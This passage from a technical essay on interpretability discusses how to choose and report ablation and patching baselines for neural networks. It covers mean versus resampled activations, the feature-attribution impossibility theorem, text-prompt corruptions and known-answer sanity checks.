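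Even a fairly specific question may not settle which value to insert. Suppose an activation y is 0 or 2, equally often, and the rest of the network outputs y². Replacing y with its mean, 1, gives an output of 1. Resampling y gives 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. What the network "typically" does could mean its output for an average activation or its average output, and the two can differ when the network is nonlinear in y.

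Someone who believes that the question determines the ablation can fairly reply that the question was still too vague. This reply moves the choice from the baseline to the wording of the question, which is an improvement because readers can judge whether a question is worth asking more easily than whether zero is a good value for layer 12. Moving the choice helps less at the start of a project, when a researcher wants to know what a component does but can't yet name a contrast. With photographs, the question may also name a contrast that nobody can produce, such as the same scene at the same moment without the dog.

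### Where the criteria conflict

For most photographs, no fill can be both realistic and uninformative. Let x_r be the content of a region and x_rest everything around it. If a fill is fully realistic, it goes with its surroundings exactly as often as real content does, so the two together follow the distribution p(x_r, x_rest). If it is also uninformative, it is independent of its surroundings. Both can hold only if

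p(x_r, x_rest) = p(x_r) × p(x_rest)

which means that the surroundings reveal nothing about the region. In the image with two equal pixels they reveal everything, so a realistic fill restores exactly what the experimenter removed.

The conflict is milder when the same content would be plausible in almost any surroundings. In Atari games with a nearly black background, black is plausible in most places, since most objects could have been somewhere else on the screen. The conflict is more severe inside a network, because the other activations almost determine the one that the experimenter replaces.

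Other pairs of criteria conflict too. When an activation is always +1 or −1 and the next layer passes it on unchanged, the optimal constant under squared error is 0, a value the activation never takes. A matched pair must preserve everything except one feature, while a total ablation must remove all the information the component carries about the input. Replacing a puppy photograph with a goat photograph is therefore not a total ablation, and using a mean activation doesn't isolate the difference between puppies and goats.

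These conflicts are a good reason to choose the baseline according to the question being asked. Some unfamiliar activations can be acceptable when measuring a component's total contribution. A study of what distinguishes two animals can use a baseline that still contains an animal.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

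- Complete: the attributions add up to the output on the input minus the average output on the baseline.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks usually meet these conditions.

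Two models with a single feature show how the proof works. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then equals 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell which effect the increase would have.

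Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour and any attribution. Whatever rule a user applies to the attribution to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart, its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two add up to at most 1, a total that random guessing also reaches.

The paper also reports experiments, since real networks might be better behaved than the worst case. On image data, integrated gradients, SHAP and simpler methods such as the gradient were all close to random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. On simple tabular data, the simpler methods could do better. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient when the changes are small enough.

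In the example, the attribution of 1 is the correct difference between the outputs at x = 1 and x = 0, so the theorem doesn't show that these attributions are false. The mistake is to use a contrast with a distant baseline to predict how the output changes near the input.

The theorem could apply to interventions on components if a researcher treats the activations of one layer as features and runs integrated gradients on the rest of the network. It doesn't directly cover activation patching, because patching effects aren't complete, meaning they don't always add up to the total change in output. For example, if the output is A × B, and both components are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, corrupting either one lowers the output by 1. The two effects add up to 2, but the total change is 1.

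Patching is also close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define the task and then query the model directly. But the one-feature example also shows a limit of patching. If x is an activation, replacing 1 with 0 lowers the output by 1 in both models but doesn't show how either model would respond to 0.9. An intervention shows only the effect of the value the experimenter inserted, so each further value needs its own run.

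*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This separate limit also concerns input features rather than components.

### Is text better off?

Word swaps also require a choice. Take a prompt in which "John and Mary" visit a shop and John gives milk to someone, so that the right continuation is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt it, each of which reveals something different:

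| Change | What patching can find |
|---|---|
| Replace the names but keep the structure | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Make Mary the giver instead of John | The identity and position of the person who receives the milk |
| Begin with "Mary and John" and make Mary the giver | The receiver's identity, but not their position in the sentence |
| Replace the second "John" with "Alice" | How the model registers that a name occurs twice |

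None of these is the neutral version of the sentence, so text also depends on a contrast. Text still has an advantage because its alternatives are discrete, so an experimenter can see at a glance that nothing else has changed, which is impossible with two photographs of animals on grass.

Changing a single word in a text prompt can satisfy several criteria at once. For the prompt "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", the model should continue with a number above 89. Changing 1889 to 1801 makes almost every continuation valid. The new prompt is still an ordinary sentence, differs from the original by one token and no longer favours late years. An image baseline with all these properties would be hard to find.

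Much of this advantage disappears outside short, artificial prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that changing "Paris is a city" to "Paris is not a city" shifts every later word by one position, so the activations of the two runs no longer line up. Misspelling a word can have the same effect by splitting it into several tokens. According to the paper, it is also probably impossible to build suitable pairs for broad abilities such as grammar or mathematics.

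Some images, such as computer-drawn charts and game frames, are as easy to control as short text prompts because they come from a list of separate facts that the experimenter can edit one at a time.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

An experiment report should name the baseline in the same sentence as the effect. For example, "Replacing this head's activation with the one from a goat photograph lowers the logit difference between 'puppy' and 'goat' by 2" gives the baseline that "This head matters for recognising dogs" leaves out. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their whole procedure precisely and to say which task they expect a circuit to perform. They also recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average, since a circuit can match the full model on average while differing from it on many individual examples.

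Using several baselines helps most if they have different weaknesses. Agreement between black and grey patches means little, because both are unfamiliar and leave a visible outline. Disagreement can be informative, as in these cases:

| Effect appears with | Little or no effect with | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Mean activations | The network needs the component's usual value, but not its variation between inputs |
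| Noise | A matched pair | The component carries something that both images share, or the noise damages the network |
| A grey patch | Inpainting | The inpainter restored the content, or the network reacted to the patch |
| One matched pair | Other pairs for the same attribute | The component responds to an accidental difference in the first pair |

Before patching, the experimenter should check the model's output in the corrupted run. With a matched pair, the model should give the second image's answer. With noise or silence, it should stop giving the original answer, but it should not give the same replacement for every input. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a language model can sometimes still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than usual, which leaves little for a patch to restore. After the patch, the experimenter can add Liu and Chen's check on later neurons,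 which needs only a set of unlabelled natural inputs.

The remaining check is to run the whole procedure on a case with a known answer. Compiled programs, toy networks and planted pathways are such cases for language models, and inserted vocals and added pixels have been used similarly for audio and games. The known answer must be based on the same contrast as the test. Otherwise a valid search method can appear to fail, as happened with Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer.

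A method can also pass because the planted case suits it. Liu and Chen treat their first three kinds of pathway as a sanity check because these produce the unusual neuron values that their test detects. They count only the fourth kind, which keeps every neuron within its natural range, as a real challenge. All their planted pathways were in language models. Planting one in an image or audio network and testing which baselines activate it would provide evidence that arguments about neutrality can't.
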